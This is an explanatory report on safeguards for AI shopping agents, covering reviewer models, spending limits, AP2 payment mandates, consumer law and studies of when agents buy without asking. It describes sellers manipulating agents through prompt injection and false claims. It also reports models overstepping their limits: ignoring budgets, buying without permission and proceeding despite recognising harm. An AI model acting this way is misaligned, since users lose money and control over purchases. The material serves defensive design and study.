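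A reviewer can also share the first model's weaknesses, as in Project Vend, where Anthropic used the same underlying model for the shop agent and its lenient supervisor. A different model may help, but its instructions and the information it receives matter too. The reviewer should receive the user's original request and the structured offer, but not the agent's conversation with the seller or its reasons for buying. Those reasons may repeat the seller's claims in language that sounds more trustworthy.

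*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a more demanding review, which prompts the model to argue against its own action before a shop's buy command runs. The model must list specific ways the action could be wrong, such as a product with a similar name or an identifier copied from the wrong record. It sees every setting in the command, including defaults it didn't choose, so it could catch a phone in the wrong colour, which a price comparison would miss.

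When code checks the price, a reviewer should be able to block a purchase that passes but not approve one that fails. Otherwise, a seller whose offer fails the check could still make the sale by persuading the reviewer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, recommends keeping spending rules separate from the model and checking the model's output before anything runs.

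## Spending limits, payment mandates and who bears the loss

If a bad offer gets past the price check, the payment system is the last chance to stop the purchase. A model may ignore a budget written into the user's request, such as "spend no more than $1,200", as some models did in bargaining tests by Zhu and colleagues. By contrast, a card issuer, wallet or payment provider enforces a spending limit by comparing the amount with a stored number and declining anything higher, so, as with the price check, nothing the seller writes can change the result.

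A spending limit only covers payments that go through the provider enforcing it. An agent that can also make bank transfers, or promise money in a conversation as the Davos agent did, can commit its user to more than the limit.

### What a limit guarantees

Suppose the provider enforces a $1,200 cap on the phone that normally costs $960. If the right phone arrives, the user has paid at most $240 over the normal price. The phone is worth $1,100 to this user, so the purchase leaves them at most $100 worse off than not buying. But if the seller never ships the phone, the user can lose the whole payment.

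| Enforced cap | Most the user can pay above $960 | Most the user can lose if nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | $240 | $1,200 |
| $1,008 | $48 | $1,008 |

Lowering the cap to $1,008 cuts the worst overpayment by 80% but the worst fraud loss by only 16%. A list of approved shops blocks payments to fake shops but doesn't limit overpayment at real ones.

A per-purchase limit also fails against many small purchases. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $50 at a time, and a planted instruction makes it buy a $50 gift card every hour. Every purchase passes, and within a day the user has lost $1,200. With a limit of l on each purchase, n purchases can cost up to n × l, and nothing restricts n. Adding a limit of B on the total changes the worst case to

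loss per period = min(n × l, B)

A limit of $200 a month would stop the agent after the fourth gift card. But the limit resets, so the agent could spend $400 in two days, with $200 on the last day of one month and $200 on the first day of the next. If nobody checked for a year, it could spend $2,400. If the permission expired after three monthly periods, the total could not exceed $600.

| Type of limit | What it stops | What still gets through |
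|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | One large payment | Many small payments |
| Per period | A run of small payments | The same loss in the next period |
| Per merchant | Payments to unknown shops | High prices at an approved shop |
| Per category | Payments to the wrong type of shop | Unwanted goods from the right type |
| Expiry date | Use of an old permission | Anything before that date |

Category limits are imprecise because a card issuer usually knows what type of shop is charging the card but not which items are being bought. A limit meant for groceries may still let the agent buy gift cards at a supermarket.

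### What the user signs

A card issuer can enforce a spending limit without knowing what the user asked for. To check the item as well, the companies involved need a reliable record of what the user has authorised. A mandate is such a record, with a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the record.

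Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025. More than 60 firms backed it, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is now taking over work on the specification.

The launch version had separate mandates for the user's intent and the final cart. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two types. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

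1. The agent puts the $1,000 phone in a cart. The shop signs a record of the cart and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app or browser, which runs on ordinary code with no language model.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the purchase. The user approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates. Each contains a hash, a short code calculated from the shop's record, so neither will work with a different cart.
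4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which checks that the user approved the current cart.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token is for this purchase and takes the payment. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts.

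### When the user is absent

The user can instead approve a purchase in advance if it meets set conditions, such as a specific phone bought from any of five named shops for at most $1,008 by Friday night. AP2 calls a mandate with such conditions "open" and one for a specific cart "closed".

1. The agent repeats what it thinks the user wants. The user approves the conditions on the trusted surface, which signs the open mandates. They include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
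2. The user leaves. The agent finds a phone and gets the shop's signed record of the cart.
3. The agent fills in closed mandates for that cart and signs them with its own key.
4. The agent presents both versions. The shop checks the items and the seller against the open Checkout Mandate, while the credential provider checks the amount, payee and other payment conditions. A condition that they don't recognise counts as failed.
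5. If either of them can't tell whether the purchase meets the conditions, it can return an error and bring the user back to approve the cart.

The standard conditions include a price range for each payment, a total budget, how often the agent may buy, and lists of acceptable items, sellers and cards. None covers product categories, though developers can add their own conditions. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. The sample mandates last one hour, but a user waiting for a price to drop would need one that lasts for weeks.

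### Gaps in the enforcement

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. This is a sound starting point, but some of the protection still depends on parties that may fail or cheat.

To protect the user's privacy, AP2 sends the item conditions to the shop and the payment conditions to the credential provider, so the shop itself checks whether it is selling a phone the user allowed. A dishonest shop could skip that check, and the credential provider would see only an acceptable amount going to an acceptable payee. The signed records could still help the user prove afterwards that the phone didn't meet the conditions.

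Ordinary code in the agent's own software also has to stop the agent from using the same open mandate for overlapping purchases. Payment companies may reject such duplicates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If the agent's code failed and nobody else checked, a mandate with a $1,200 cap could pay for two phones costing $2,400 in total.

Limiting repeat purchases requires a running total, but AP2's budget condition counts only the spending under one mandate. Two mandates with $200 budgets therefore allow $400 in total, unless the card has its own limit.

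The documentation defines the price range in cents, so a cap of $1,200 is written as 120000, but its example of a total budget appears to be in dollars. A developer who entered 120000 as the budget, meaning $1,200, could authorise $120,000.

### Hiding the cap from the negotiator

The negotiating model shouldn't have access to the cap, for the same reasons that it shouldn't have access to the user's budget. The cap works just as well when it is hidden from the model, because the provider compares the charge with it.

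In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandates, so an agent built around a single model would have access to the cap. A developer can avoid this by having ordinary code add the amount and handle the signing. That code could also enforce a lower limit than the mandate's, such as the $1,008 ceiling from the price check.

A declined payment can reveal the cap too. If a shop sees a charge of $1,250 fail and one of $1,190 succeed, it knows roughly what the cap is. The agent's software should therefore reject any price above the cap before anything reaches the shop's checkout.

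The spending cap can also leak through the shop's payment processor, and this leak is harder to close. When the user is absent, the processor receives the payment conditions, including the cap, and AP2 allows a shop to be its own processor. That shop would learn the cap too late to raise the agreed price, but it could remember the cap for the user's next visit.

### Valid mandates for bad deals

A valid mandate proves that the user authorised a purchase, either directly or through conditions, but not that the price was fair or that the seller told the truth. If the user's only price condition is a maximum of $1,200, the phone at $1,150 passes every check. In AP2's own example, a pair of trainers costs $199 and the cap is $200. The purchase would still pass if other shops sold them for $120.

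AP2's documentation lists poor purchase decisions caused by prompt injection as a threat. It relies on the shop's signature to protect the details of the offer and on the user's conditions to limit how bad a purchase can be. A seller can still persuade the agent to choose a more expensive product that meets those conditions, as in the experiment by Louck and colleagues.

In a dispute, the signed records help a user whose agent bought the wrong phone, because the conditions show which phone the user wanted. But a seller who talked an agent into paying $1,150 can produce the same kind of record to show that the user allowed the payment.

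### Other systems in late 2026

Other payment systems address different parts of the problem. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online analysis of AP2, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check which agent is contacting it, while the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, connects a chatbot to a shop's checkout. Confirming that an agent is genuine doesn't show the shop what the user asked the agent to buy.

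American Express published a system called Intent Intelligence on 13 October. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* says the system records the user's instructions, such as the shop and maximum budget, and has the user approve them. The system then creates an identifier and a token for those instructions. The agent uses these to obtain a payment credential with matching limits. American Express, as the card issuer, gets the instructions before the purchase and can compare them with the charge.

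In September, EMVCo, the technical body that manages card payment standards, asked for comments on a draft framework for an industry-wide record of what users have authorised. Shops, issuers and networks could register and look up these authorisations through "Intent Services". The framework focuses on cases where the record changes over time, such as repeat purchases and cumulative budgets, so it could address the problem of keeping a running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that these companies don't routinely exchange such information today.

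| System | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Signed conditions or a signed cart, linked to the payment | Version 0.2 published; FIDO Alliance continuing the work |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | Proof of which agent is contacting the shop | Launched October 2025 |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | A link from the chatbot to the shop's checkout and Stripe payments | Announced September 2025 |
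| ChatGPT Wallet (OpenAI) | A substitute card number and approval of each purchase | Launched November 2026; spending limits planned |
| Intent Intelligence (American Express) | Approved instructions that reach the issuer before the purchase | Published October 2026, with no live integrations at that point |
| EMVCo framework | A shared record of the user's instructions | Draft; public comments closed on 30 September |

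Mastercard has a competing product, Agent Pay. In November, Visa also released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

These systems can overlap. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for the wider shopping process, can carry both AP2 mandates in its checkout messages. Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payment company Ant International to make their protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Until that work succeeds, a user's protection will depend on which combination of agent, shop and card they use.

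### The banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, six banks (Ofonagoro, 2026), including NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One and New Zealand's ASB, warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and privacy breaches. In their report, the banks supported shopping agents but argued that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protection.

*AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes two dangers. An agent may ask for the user's card details and type them directly into a website, which gives the shop the real card number instead of a limited token. It may also steer the user towards a payment method with weaker protection, and the user may then lose the right to dispute the charge.

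The banks also wrote that customers didn't know whether they would be protected or whom to contact if something went wrong. They plan to discuss proposals with policymakers, including disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction and more openness about how agents make decisions. Banks earn money from card payments and handle many disputes, so they have an interest in these rules. The Reuters report describes risks and customers' fears but gives no figures for losses.

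### American Express's cover for agent errors

American Express plans to refund some purchases that agents get wrong. It announced Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026, but its terms still describe the cover as something it will offer "in the future". In October it had not yet published the full terms, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

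American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out these conditions:

- The user must pay with a US credit card issued by American Express.
- American Express must have registered the agent, and the agent's developer must use the company's software kit.
- The agent must send American Express the instructions that the user approved.
- The purchase must differ from those instructions.
- The user must first try to return the item to the shop, where possible.

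A successful claim would cover the full price and other reasonable costs of the error. American Express may reject a claim if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product or a "really nice" one. It can also change the terms at any time.

The cover protects users better against an agent's mistakes than against manipulation. Suppose the user approved a new, unlocked phone for at most $1,200. If the agent bought a locked phone, the purchase would clearly differ from the instructions. If a seller persuaded it to pay $1,150 for the right phone, the purchase would still follow them. The user would have a claim only with a stricter instruction, such as a maximum of $1,008, and the payment controls should then have blocked the purchase anyway.

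### Who bears the loss under current law

If no one has volunteered to cover the loss, the user has to rely on general payment and consumer law. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told a conference panel that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

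When a thief uses a card, the bank usually bears most of the loss. If a seller deceives an agent that has permission to pay, the payment probably counts as authorised, so the user needs a claim based on what the seller said or failed to deliver. Lawmakers wrote these rules for people, and how courts will apply them to software is uncertain.

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. This protection doesn't apply when the person using the card has actual, implied or apparent authority, and an agent the user has connected to the card probably has it. The user can still dispute the charge if the goods never arrive or aren't what the seller agreed to deliver. If the seller lied about goods that did arrive, the user may have a claim against the card issuer, but normally only for purchases over $50 made in their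 home state or within 100 miles of home, a location condition poorly suited to online shopping.

Debit cards fall under Regulation E, which offers less protection than the rules for credit cards. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, a cardholder who lets a relative or colleague use the card is fully liable if that person spends more than allowed, unless the cardholder has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. If courts treated agents the same way, a user whose agent exceeded the budget in its prompt would bear the loss. The Federal Trade Commission recommends credit cards for online shopping because of their protections, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers*.

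In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment, though the payer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss. A payment is authorised if the payer consented to it. This test is hard to apply to agents because the rules assume that a person approves each transaction. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review identified this gap in July.

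UK credit card users have a stronger right when a seller lies. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the card company shares the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. A user whose agent bought a phone because of an invented award could argue that the seller misrepresented it, but the card company might reply that the user never read the claim.

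UK banks must also reimburse many victims of bank transfer scams, up to £85,000. Those rules don't cover card payments, and it is unclear whether they apply when the scammer deceived only the agent.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive normally limits a user's loss from unauthorised payments to €50, but it does not protect users against bad purchases they authorised. For most online payments, it also requires strong authentication that ties the user's approval to a specific amount and payee. This requirement is difficult to apply when a user approves conditions in advance and the agent chooses the shop later.

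Consumers in the UK and the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery. This is the simplest remedy for overpayment, because a user who finds the same product cheaper elsewhere can return it without proving that anyone lied. The right doesn't cover purchases from private sellers or tickets for a particular date, and it is little use against a shop that has disappeared. US federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases, so users there depend on the shop's return policy.

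The table shows the likely position for a credit card purchase.

| What happened | United States | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card | User bears at most $50 | User usually bears at most £35 | User usually bears at most €50 |
| The shop never delivered | User can dispute the charge | Card company shares liability above £100 | Depends on national law and the card network's refund rules |
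| The seller lied about the product | Limited claim against the issuer | Card company shares liability above £100 | Claim against the seller, or cancellation |
| The agent overpaid an honest seller | User, unless the shop accepts a return | User, unless they cancel in time | User, unless they cancel in time |

Some of these rules may soon change. The EU is preparing a third directive and a new Payment Services Regulation. In the UK, a Treasury consultation that closed on 6 October covered agentic payments, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *UK Payment Services Regulation* (2026). GoCardless reports that the government plans to address legal liability when agents make transactions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has also published guidance for companies that offer financial agents. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026),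 the FCA warns that these products can blur the protections consumers receive for their money and data.

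## When the agent should ask before buying

When an agent overpays an honest seller, the user usually bears the loss, so it is best to catch the mistake before the agent pays. A confirmation step, where the agent waits for the user's approval, gives the user a chance to do this. The user may spot problems that price checks and spending caps miss, such as a shoe that is probably too narrow, but only if the agent asks at the right time and the screen shows what is wrong.

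### Where products ask now

Most shopping agents ask for approval just before payment. Google's agentic checkout tracks an item's price and notifies the shopper when it falls to a target they set. The notification leads to a review page that, according to Google, shows the item, merchant, delivery address, payment method, original price, new price and target. The software places the order only after the shopper taps "Buy for me". Google says the purchase fails if the price changes significantly after that, so approval at one price doesn't cover a much higher one.

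Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* describes a similar review of the order after the shopper selects "Buy" in the Gemini web app. When Google launched agentic checkout, a Google executive promised it would always ask permission before buying, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Google debuts agentic checkout and AI Mode shopping features for the holidays* (2025).

OpenAI has tried both a fixed confirmation step and a flexible one. Instant Checkout asked users to click "Buy" and then confirm the order, shipping and payment details, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, paused for confirmation "when needed", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. ChatGPT Wallet now requires approval for every purchase. A fixed step is safer if ordinary software enforces it, because a model can fail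 to ask, as OpenAI's Operator did with the grocery order described earlier.

Asking the user only at the end can also make the task take longer. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents on multi-step tasks and corrected their mistakes. The researchers compared one check at the end with several along the way, timed to minimise the expected length of the whole task. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. A shopping agent could show its shortlist before it starts to negotiate, when a misread request is easy to fix. It would still need approval for the final order, because the seller can change the terms in between.

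### What the user needs to see

ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to review the seller, exact item, quantity, total price and payment method before they authorise an order, and to check the return policy. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes four principles for approval screens in general. The screen should quote the user's original instruction, show the exact action, state its overall effect in one sentence, and let the user inspect the evidence.

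For the phone offered at $1,150, the screen could look like this:

| What to show | Example | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | "New, unlocked, no more than $1,200" | The user's own message |
| Seller | Company name, time in business, outside ratings | Company register and an independent review site |
| Exact item | Model, storage, condition, network lock, quantity | The cart, matched by part number |
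| Total price | $1,150 with delivery and tax | The checkout page |
| Return terms | 14 days, buyer pays postage | The shop's published terms |
| Alternatives | Same phone for $940 elsewhere; median $960 | The price check |
| Overall effect | "This costs $190 more than the median price" | Calculated from the rows above |

The last two rows matter most for overpayment. Google's review page shows that a price has fallen, but the details listed for it don't include other shops' prices. Without alternatives on the screen, people tend to consider only what the agent picked. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people watched recordings of Operator shopping and using other websites. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted a box of trash bags, then went back to the site and realised the bags might be too small.

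The agent should not write this screen. In the experiment by Louck and colleagues, some sellers falsely claimed that a more expensive product had replaced a discontinued one. An agent that believed this could repeat it in its summary, and the user would read the seller's lie as advice from their own assistant. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by recording the agent's actions and ignoring its account of them. Shopping software would also have to label any unverified statement as the seller's claim, since the cart itself can contain such statements.

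### A rule for when to ask

An agent that asks about everything saves its user little effort. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the purchase is bad, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose the agent is about to pay $1,150 for a phone, there is a 5% chance that it could have bought the phone for $960, and an interruption costs the user $2. The expected loss is 0.05 × $190, or $9.50, which is more than $2, so the agent should ask.

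The agent should ask when the chance of a bad purchase is greater than c/L. That threshold is about 1% for the $190 overpayment and 0.2% for a $960 phone that might never arrive. For an $8 tube of toothpaste it is 25%, so the agent can usually reorder toothpaste without asking.

The $2 is an assumption, and reading time alone would cost less. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds to decide using the most informative screen, which is worth about 28 cents at $30 an hour. The rest of the $2 would cover annoyance and delay, though a delay could cost much more if the user is asleep and the offer expires.

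### Why the agent shouldn't estimate the risk

The rule fails if a manipulated agent supplies the numbers. Suppose the seller convinces the agent that $1,150 is the normal price. The agent then sets L to zero, calculates an expected loss of zero and buys without asking. More successful manipulation therefore makes the agent less likely to ask the user.

Even an agent that recognises a problem may carry on. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where they sometimes had to stop to avoid harming someone. When asked about the same pages, the models identified most of the harms they went on to commit. Asking them before they confirmed an action reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points, or 11.5 points with extended reasoning. When the crucial fact had appeared in an email several screens earlier, they said to stop in just 2% to 14% of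 harmful tasks. Similarly, in the *Dark Patterns* tests, Claude 3.7 noticed a duplicate item in its basket and checked out anyway.

The estimates should therefore come from software that doesn't read the seller's messages. A price check can supply L. The chance of a bad purchase is harder to estimate, so a developer could instead require the agent to ask in certain situations, for example when the seller is unrated, the sale is final or the product has no reference price. The developer could let the agent ask more often than these rules require, but never less often.

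### Sixteen models and fifteen people

The October 2026 study by Shimizu and colleagues examined when models buy without asking and when people would want them to. Each case described one product or hotel room and a shopper with a particular concern, such as whether clothes fit. In the starting offer, the item suited the shopper's taste, the product information addressed the concern, returns were allowed, the price was normal and there was plenty of stock. The researchers then usually changed one factor at a time (evidence, reversibility, price or urgency), though a few cases combined two changes.

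Fifteen annotators gave 1,110 answers on 270 cases. Each annotator played the shopper and chose the most the agent was allowed to do on its own: not buy, confirm first or buy automatically. The researchers gave the same kinds of cases to sixteen models from four families of developers, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They also varied the user's instruction in five steps, from telling the agent to ask if there was any doubt to telling it not to bother checking.

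The table shows how often the models, taken together, held back from buying.

| Problem with the offer | Strictest instruction | Loosest instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or conflicting evidence, clothing | 100% | 60% |
| Missing or conflicting evidence, hotels | 98% | 59% |
| No returns, clothing | 92% | 17% |
| No refund, hotels | 81% | 10% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. Under the loosest instruction, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models still held back from buying nearly every time the evidence was weak, while the mini models almost never did. In 60% of purchases made on weak evidence, the model had read the product information correctly and marked the evidence as missing or conflicting, but bought anyway.

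Low-stock messages did little in most of the listing experiments, but here, under the loosest instruction, adding one to an offer with weak evidence raised purchases by 12 percentage points on average, and by up to 40 points for a single model. A seller could therefore gain by creating urgency when the agent should be asking questions.

The models disagreed about whether to buy from new, unrated sellers at very low, unexplained prices. When an unrated seller charged a normal price, two Gemini 2.5 models bought about a quarter of the time. People disagreed about the suspicious discount too. Of 62 answers, 24 were against buying, 23 for asking first and 15 for buying automatically. The models almost always bought or refused without asking.

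Even when nothing was wrong with the offer, annotators withheld permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers. Across the study, they wanted the agent to confirm before buying about half the time. The models asked for confirmation in only 4% of cases when instructed to complete the purchase and avoid bothering the user. When an annotator had not allowed an automatic purchase, Gemini 2.5 Pro still made one 39% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B did so 87% of the time.

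### Predicting one person's answer

People disagree about when an agent may buy without asking, so Shimizu and colleagues tried to predict when each annotator would allow an automatic purchase. They fitted a simple statistical model to some of a person's answers and tested it on the rest. With 30 to 40 answers used for fitting, the median score was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, and individual scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.93.

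That is useful but less impressive than it sounds. In a related comparison, always guessing a person's most common answer was right 68% of the time, while two versions of the learned model were right 78% and 82% of the time. At that accuracy, an agent would still make many purchases its user wanted to approve, or ask about many it could have made on its own. The predictions also didn't carry over between clothing and hotels for the one annotator tested. As a group, the annotators allowed automatic purchases 50% of the time for hotels and 25% of the time for clothing.

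The researchers also turned each person's pattern into a short written policy, such as "confirm first when nonreturnable", and gave it to the models. The rate of unauthorised automatic purchases fell by an average of 35 percentage points. GPT-5-mini went from making 74% of the purchases its user had not allowed to making 20%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 42% to 11%, but Qwen3-Next-80B still made 48%. The researchers tested each policy on the same cases they had derived it from, so the experiment measures how well models follow a policy but not how well the policy would work on new purchases.

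The study's main limit is that the annotators were playing roles. They judged invented offers on behalf of other shoppers, and nobody could lose money. People might be more cautious with their own card, or less cautious when tired and in a hurry. Two of the fifteen annotators co-wrote the paper and supplied about 30% of the answers, though removing their answers left the main results unchanged. The other annotators came from the authors' network.

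Agreement between annotators was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No annotator judged the same case twice, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from individuals judging inconsistently. None of the cases included false product information.

### How often people catch a bad purchase

An approval step protects the user only if the user rejects bad purchases. Nobody appears to have measured whether users do this in a working shop with real money, but three 2026 experiments come close.

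*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people on nine tasks with compromised agents. In the most relevant task, participants chose a way to travel while a corrupted tool inflated one company's price to favour a competitor. Only 7.9% noticed anything wrong when the software showed a warning at the start of the session, and 15% when an alert interrupted them. The researchers asked about this afterwards and counted "unsure" as noticing. Their table lists 60 people in the alert group, and each person did only three of the nine tasks, so the 15% may represent about three people.

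In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, including a $25 airport lounge pass and $12 travel insurance. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers safe and unsafe requests from an agent, some about procurement. The volunteers saw one of four screens, ranging from a short description to a full one that stated the overall effect.

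| What people had to catch | Warning or approval method | Share who caught it |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor's inflated price (Li and colleagues) | Warning at the start | 7.9% |
| A competitor's inflated price (Li and colleagues) | Alert that interrupts | 15% |
| An unrequested $25 lounge pass (Yan) | Approval of every action | 68% |
| Unrequested $12 insurance (Yan) | Approval of every action | 65% |
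| Various forbidden actions (Hossain and colleagues) | Short description | 45% |
| Various forbidden actions (Hossain and colleagues) | Full screen with overall effect | 76% |

These studies are too different for a strict comparison, but the pattern makes sense. Anyone who remembers the original request can see that it didn't include a lounge pass, but an inflated price looks normal unless the screen shows another price beside it. The people in the Hossain study may have been more alert than real shoppers, because half the requests they saw were unsafe.

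Most of the improvement in the Hossain study came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with a short description to 32.5% with a full log of what the agent had done. Reorganising the same facts around the overall effect lowered the figure to 24.2%, but the study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this further drop. People also refused 14% of legitimate requests with this last version, compared with 8% with the short description.

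To allow for missed problems, the rule needs one more term. If q is the chance that the user catches a bad purchase, asking is worthwhile when

p × q × L > c

Suppose a purchase has a 5% chance of a $190 loss, and interrupting the user costs $2. If q is 15%, asking is worth only $1.43, less than the interruption costs. If q is 76%, asking is worth $7.22. Whether the agent should ask can therefore depend on how informative the screen is.

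Human supervision helped in the *Dark Patterns* study. Compared with people who used the websites themselves, people supervising Operator avoided more manipulative designs in 10 of 16 tasks, did equally well in four and worse in two. When a site slipped an extra item into the basket, avoidance rose from 70% without the agent to 100% with it. When a site hid important information, avoidance was only 20% without the agent and 33% with it. Supervisors often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, so they avoided some tricks without recognising them.

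Much of the harm remains when consumers check an agent's choices only occasionally. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated a market in which a platform and its sellers both exploited agents' biases. When consumers ignored 10% to 20% of the agents' recommendations and chose the best product themselves, the harm fell by only 9% to 20%. When they overrode half, it fell by 59%. These estimates are optimistic because the simulated consumers always knew which product was best.

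### Approval fatigue

Users may also stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. Direct evidence from shopping is scarce, but programmers who supervise AI agents already face this problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code from AI agents approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments, which suggests they were checking less carefully. Some of the change may still be justified trust in agents that had done good work.

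Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on computer files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, some also among those 80, the agent asked for approval without explaining what the action would do. A shopper who buys a few things a week won't face hundreds of requests, but one whose agent reorders groceries and compares subscriptions might start approving requests by habit.

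Yan's results show that fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions. One group set its own rules in advance for spending and other kinds of action, which reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. When the agent asked people in this group about the lounge pass, 61% approved it, compared with 32% of those who were asked about every action. People may have assumed that their own rules had already screened out bad requests. The comparison isn't fully random, though, because people in the first group saw a request only if they had chosen to be asked. Everyone was also supervising a simulation, so a careless approval had no real consequences.

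The best way to limit fatigue is to ask only when a purchase has a specific problem. Under the loosest instruction Shimizu and colleagues tested, the separate evidence check described earlier would have sent the user 181 requests, compared with 657 if every purchase needed confirmation. Each request should also give a reason the user can check, such as "This seller has no ratings," because a bare "Approve this purchase?" makes it easy to say yes without looking.

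### What consumers say they want

Consumers are much more willing to let agents shop than to let them pay. Shimizu and colleagues cite an Accenture survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. The Paypers reports that Riskified, which sells fraud prevention, found that 16% of consumers were comfortable with an agent spending their money on its own, even with permission, and 55% were not comfortable at all. When asked for their biggest concern, 31% chose the security of their payment details and 12% chose a scammer manipulating the agent.

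Survey responses are consistent with this. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports that completing a purchase was the least common use among regular users of AI answer services surveyed in the US, the UK and Canada in March 2026. Low use could also reflect how few shops supported such purchases at the time.

People who want to approve purchases may not scrutinise them. In Yan's study, 31 of the 35 people who set their own rules told the agent to ask before spending money. When it asked them about the lounge pass they hadn't requested, 19 of the 31 said yes.
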